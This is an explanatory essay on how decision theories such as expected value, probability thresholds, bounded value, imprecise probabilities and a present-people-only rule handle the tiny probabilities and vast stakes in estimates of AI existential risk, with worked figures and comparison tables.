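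Beckstead and Thomas show that some version of this problem affects every fanatical theory, including those that don't use expected value. Philosophers still disagree about how much the arguments for fanaticism prove. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examined two of them, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* later defended the argument from ancient Egypt against Russell's objections.

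Infinite value is an even bigger problem for a galaxy-scale estimate. Wilkinson's main example is a $2,000 donation that could either save one person from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy people live in the far future. A fanatic must fund the research even if its chance of success is 10<sup>−100</sup>. By the same reasoning, any chance of affecting infinitely many lives outweighs all 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> lives in the Milky Way, so a consistent fanatic might ignore the galaxy. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops a method for comparing infinite outcomes, and the method is also fanatical in this sense. Its author is not sure that a better theory of infinity would help, because large finite numbers cause much the same problem.

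### Ignoring very small probabilities

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in the early 18th century. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting 50 tails in a row, though he thinks other people could reasonably choose a different one.

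Any of these thresholds rules out the 10<sup>−20</sup> gamble. Ignoring remote possibilities also makes everyday life easier. A reader of Kosonen's interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. Without that habit, the reader would probably have tried hard not to move.

A rule of ignoring risks below a probability threshold gives different answers depending on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose there's a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction in the next 100 years. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance that it happens in any particular hour is about 1 in 9 million. Someone using Buffon's threshold could ignore each hour's risk, and so ignore the whole 10%.

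Tail discounting avoids this problem by ranking all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, up to the chosen threshold. However, it makes tiny differences near the threshold matter enormously. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance just below the threshold of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. Kosonen adds that someone who follows this rule could end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

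### Putting a limit on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap the total value of lives, with each extra life adding less than the one before. Suppose saving *n* lives has a value of *n* ÷ (*n* + 10<sup>12</sup>), which approaches one as *n* grows. Saving a million lives is then worth about 10<sup>−6</sup>, while the gamble is worth 10<sup>−20</sup>. The 10<sup>14</sup> future lives on Earth are worth 0.99 and a full galaxy is worth almost exactly one, so settling the galaxy adds only about 1%.

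The main difficulty is that the value of what we do here then depends on what exists elsewhere. If other galaxies already contain 10<sup>20</sup> good lives, total value is so close to the limit that saving a million people on Earth is worth 10<sup>16</sup> times less than if those galaxies were empty. Beckstead and Thomas think it's implausible that ending extreme poverty could become trivial because life went well in remote galaxies long ago.

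A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to accept, because it implies that if an AI had already created an enormous amount of suffering, creating ten times more would hardly matter. Kosonen also shows that people who add up welfare and then cap its value may have to choose options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

### Which probabilities are tiny for AI

The probability of AI catastrophe doesn't look tiny. In the 2022 tournament, even the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is well above Buffon's threshold. *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism* points out that a moral theory can demand huge sacrifices without being fanatical if the sacrifices are likely to work. Halting AI development to remove a 5% risk would be an example, provided the halt did remove it. But the probability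 might be much lower than forecasters think. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI fail, other causes such as poverty and global health may deserve more attention.

The tiny probabilities are mostly those of one person making a difference. *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* gives Kosonen's estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. It assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years and that the money would remove a hundredth of that risk. If the effect is proportional to the spending, a $10,000 donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, which is below Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability but above Monton's.

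Tarsney's estimate is much lower, at 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> for $1 million. With Monton's threshold, a $1 million grant would count but a donation of less than about $25,000 would not. It seems odd that ten small donations could be worthless separately but valuable if combined into one.

According to Kosonen, the strongest reason for people who ignore tiny probabilities to reject longtermism is that each person has only a small chance of making a difference. But Kosonen argues that this reasoning leads to disaster when many people have to act together. Suppose 100,000 people each control a missile with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping an asteroid. If firing requires a small sacrifice and each person ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, nobody fires and everyone dies. If they all fired, they would have a 99.3% chance of stopping it.

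The obvious remedy is to consider what the whole group can achieve. A commenter on *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* objected that a utilitarian, who cares only about outcomes, has no reason to do that, because each person controls only their own missile and not the other 99,999. That's a good objection to the remedy, but it doesn't make ignoring the missile more sensible. Kokotajlo (2018) similarly argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it's hard to find a rule that dismisses longtermist projects without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

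The chance of a vast future may also be tiny, and here discounting does less damage to ordinary judgement. Someone who gives a full galaxy a one-in-a-million chance could leave it out under Buffon's threshold and still care a lot about AI. According to *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen assumes that $10,000 spent on malaria nets saves about 2.5 lives. Spending it on AI safety would save more if over 25 billion lives were at stake. A population of 11 billion, each living 80 years, would reach that number in about 180 years. (Kosonen's own figure is 265 years, which is still very short compared with a million.)

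### When an action could do good or harm

This section has so far considered only actions with a known chance of helping. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny fraction of our actions' eventual effects. Sparing one stranger's life, for example, could affect which people exist centuries later. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

Greaves replied in 2016 that many unforeseen effects cancel out, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. She was more worried about cases with serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. In 2021 Andreas Mogensen applied imprecise probabilities to such cases, using a range or set of probabilities where the evidence does not support a single number. He argued that someone who cares about all future effects may be unable to say whether it is better to give to a malaria charity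 or to one that grants wishes to sick children.

Research on controlling AI is similar, since it might make AI systems safer but might also help companies build dangerous ones sooner. Suppose the evidence is consistent with anything from a one-in-a-million fall in the probability of catastrophe to a one-in-two-million rise, and the alternative is a health programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives.

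| Effect of the research on risk | With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | With 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 in a million | 100 million lives gained | 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> lives gained |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Rises by 1 in 2 million | 50 million lives lost | 2.5 × 10<sup>34</sup> lives lost |

The research is far better than the health programme under some of these probabilities and far worse under others, so expected value gives no ranking. One proposed rule allows any option unless another is better under every probability in the range, so it would permit either choice. A more cautious rule compares the worst cases and favours the health programme. A larger future doesn't resolve the choice, because it multiplies the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor.

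The trouble comes from not knowing whether the research helps or harms. If it were certain to reduce the risk, by somewhere between one in ten billion and one in a million, the gain would be between 10,000 and 100 million lives even in the smaller future. The research would then beat the health programme throughout that range, despite a 10,000-fold uncertainty about how much it helped.

The range was used because the evidence didn't support any particular weights, so averaging over it, as a critic might propose, would require weights the evidence can't justify. Equal weights on the two ends, for example, produce an expected gain of 25 million lives. It may be more useful to look for actions that are unlikely to increase the risk, or to do research that could rule out one end of the range. The health programme's effect on the risk is uncertain too, because the people it saves will have children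 and jobs, and might even affect when advanced AI arrives.

### Counting only people alive now

Some assessors might prefer to ignore the far future in their decisions. Tarsney describes evidence that experts' political and economic forecasts get much worse within about five years, though they remain better than chance. Tarsney also knows of no collection of forecasts that extends more than a century ahead. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no reasonable person would rely on a forecast going beyond a few centuries. Barnett takes a similar view of AI policy.

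This is a sensible rule for most policies, but one effect of extinction is unusually easy to predict. If everyone dies in 2080, nobody will be alive in 2180. The effects over millions of years are much less certain, because another species or an AI might take humanity's place. In a 2019 talk, Tarsney saw a weak case for a compromise in which people look thousands or millions of years ahead, but not billions or trillions.

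AI risk would still be important under the rule. Under Kosonen's cautious assumptions, a $10,000 donation to AI safety saves an average of 0.8 lives among the eight billion people alive today, compared with 2.5 for malaria nets. If the risk of extinction from AI is 1% rather than 0.1%, and the money still removes the same fraction of it, the donation saves eight. So the better donation depends on which forecasters are right about the probability, although their disagreement hardly affects a galaxy-scale total.

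### What an assessor would report

Suppose an existential catastrophe from AI has a 1% probability. Without one, humanity would have 10<sup>14</sup> future lives on Earth, plus a one-in-a-million chance of filling the galaxy with 5 × 10<sup>40</sup>. In the imprecise case, the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, and the chance of filling the galaxy anywhere from zero to one in a million.

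| Approach | What to report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | One expected loss | 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> lives |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | One expected loss without the galaxy | 10<sup>12</sup> lives |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | One expected loss with the galaxy | 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> lives |
| Put a limit on value | A probability, with no count of lives | 1% chance of a loss near the limit |
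| Use imprecise probabilities | A range | 10<sup>10</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> lives |
| Count only people alive now | Expected deaths | 80 million |

A reader who sees only the figure of 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> can't tell that nearly all of it depends on a one-in-a-million chance, or work out what the figure would be without that chance. If an assessor separately lists the probability of catastrophe, the population today, the future population on Earth and the chance of a galactic future, readers can calculate the loss using the estimates they accept. To choose between policies, they also need an estimate of how much each policy would raise or lower the risk.
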